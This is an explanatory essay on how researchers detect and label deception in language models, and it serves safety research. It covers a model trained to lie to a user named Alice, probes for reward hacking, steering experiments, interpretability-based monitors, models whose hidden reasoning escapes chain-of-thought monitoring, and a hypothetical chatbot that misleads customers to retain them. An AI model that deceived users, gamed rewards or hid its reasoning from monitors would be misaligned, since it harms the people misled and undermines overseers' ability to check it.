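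If a dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from a trained habit and not keeping track of what the owner believes. The same test applies to language models. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. That model is probably responding to the name, regardless of what Alice comes to believe, so calling its answers "deceptive" would confuse a habit with a strategy for misleading her.

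Bad labels can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose that of 100 examples labelled deceptive, 90 are role-play and 10 are strategic deception. A probe that detected only role-play would catch 90% of the examples but none of the strategic deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around the problem and find each helpful but insufficient. Researchers could look for statements that a model represents as false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could train a model to deceive, as Marks and colleagues trained one to exploit reward models, but they would have to check its motives as carefully as any other model's. They could also take labels from a model's written reasoning. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think this method is sound for the models of 2025 but doubt that it will remain so.

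### A "deception" unit in an honest model

Suppose a chatbot has a unit accurately labelled "deception". A student asks for a summary of *Othello*, and the chatbot has to keep track of Iago's lies. Another student asks for a new speech for Iago, and the chatbot writes false statements without misleading the student. A third user pastes in an email from a supposed bank, and the chatbot warns that it is a fraud. The unit could correctly be strongly active in all three conversations, even though the chatbot is deceiving nobody.

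Like "poisoning", the label identifies a topic but not a speaker or a listener. To support a claim of deception, the state would have to represent the chatbot's own statement to this user as false and as something the user should believe.

Intervening on the unit would not settle the matter either. Removing it might spoil the summary, weaken Iago's speech and let the fraudulent email through. The unit would make a difference in all three conversations, just as it would in a real attempt to deceive.

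The steering experiment in *AuditBench* shows how misleading a label such as "honesty" can be. Sheshadri and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations in honest and dishonest responses and added it to the model's activations. The agent should have found more of the models' hidden behaviours if this had made them honest, but it found far fewer, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. Steering may have made the models sound more candid without making their answers more accurate.

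Cheating on a task is probably easier to label than deception, because researchers can often check whether a program does what it should. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by means that the designers did not intend. The company built probes that detect the signal as the model works. The probes are useful for catching cheating, but such a signal alone does not justify the word "know". The signal might represent the fact that the model is cheating, or only the kind of situation in which models tend to cheat.

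### Monitors in use

Anthropic is applying interpretability to safety before these questions are settled. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic bases some of its monitors for models in use on tools of this kind. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

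The need for such tools has grown because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about a year, these developments justified the doubt that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had expressed about taking labels from written reasoning.

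A monitor can be worth running even if it can't establish a model's reasons, because it only has to raise the chance of finding a problem enough to justify a closer look. An investigation after an incident needs more evidence. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and a monitor's alarm is only initial evidence of that.

### A false answer from a fully documented model

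Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found a cause of a model's false answers and largely reversed its effect. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that harm-detection features interacted with a refusal feature, which turned the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

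The researchers present these results as preliminary. Even if the results are right, they don't show that Haiku was trying to mislead anyone. Guessing between two options gives about 50%, so 48.1% is what one would expect from a model that had lost track of the correct option. A model that kept track of it and always chose the other would score close to zero. But a mixture of honest answers and deliberately wrong ones could also average 48.1%, so the score doesn't rule out deception on particular questions.

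The chatbot that gave a false answer about cancelling a subscription is a harder test. Suppose its architecture guarantees the role of every unit, including those in the backbone, and an engineer has a complete record of the run, including the random numbers.

| Question about the answer "No" | What the record contributes |
|---|---|
| How much did each unit favour "No" over "Yes" at the last step? | Settles it |
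| Would this run have produced "Yes" without the "customer retention" unit? | Settles it, since the engineer can run it again |
| Could a given unit have influenced the answer directly? | Settles it, wherever a connection is missing |
| Which parts of the prompt led to "No"? | Narrows it down, but there are too many combinations of changes to try them all |
| Did the chatbot have the correct information? | Narrows it down to states that might carry the information |
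| Did it represent "No" as false? | Needs further experiments |
| Did it aim to make the customer believe "No"? | Needs further experiments |
| Is keeping customers one of its goals? | Needs further experiments |

The engineer could begin by testing what the chatbot represents as true. She has an employee ask it to correct a help page that says customers must phone to cancel. If it adds that they can also cancel online, it has the correct information, at least in that conversation. She then looks for an internal state that separates true from false statements about cancelling, settles on a rule for reading it, and then checks whether the state was present when the chatbot told the customer "No", because a different prompt can change what a model represents as true. She should also replace the state and see whether the chatbot's other statements about cancelling change to match.

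Next she varies what the customer believes by having them write that they have the online cancellation form open. Repeating the falsehood would do little for a chatbot whose goal is to be believed, but a chatbot that says it out of habit may repeat it anyway. However, the message also gives the chatbot information about the form, so a chatbot that was honestly mistaken might correct itself. A better test compares a customer who has the form open with one who has seen it but now doubts their memory, because both messages contain the same information but only the second customer is easy to mislead.

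To test whether the chatbot said "No" in order to keep the customer, the engineer removes that reason by having the customer mention that they have just renewed for a year and only want to know how cancelling works. As a control, she tries a message that mentions renewal but leaves the customer's decision open. Then she has customers ask about prices or rival services, where the chatbot can't use its original answer, to see whether it misleads them there too. Finally, she removes anything in the prompt that might make the conversation look like a training exercise for sales staff, in case the chatbot was playing a role.

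Deception would be the best explanation if the chatbot corrected the page for the employee, represented "No" as false while telling it to customers, and misled only people who might believe it and leave. If it said "No" to everyone, including the employee, the problem would probably be an outdated help page that the company needs to correct.
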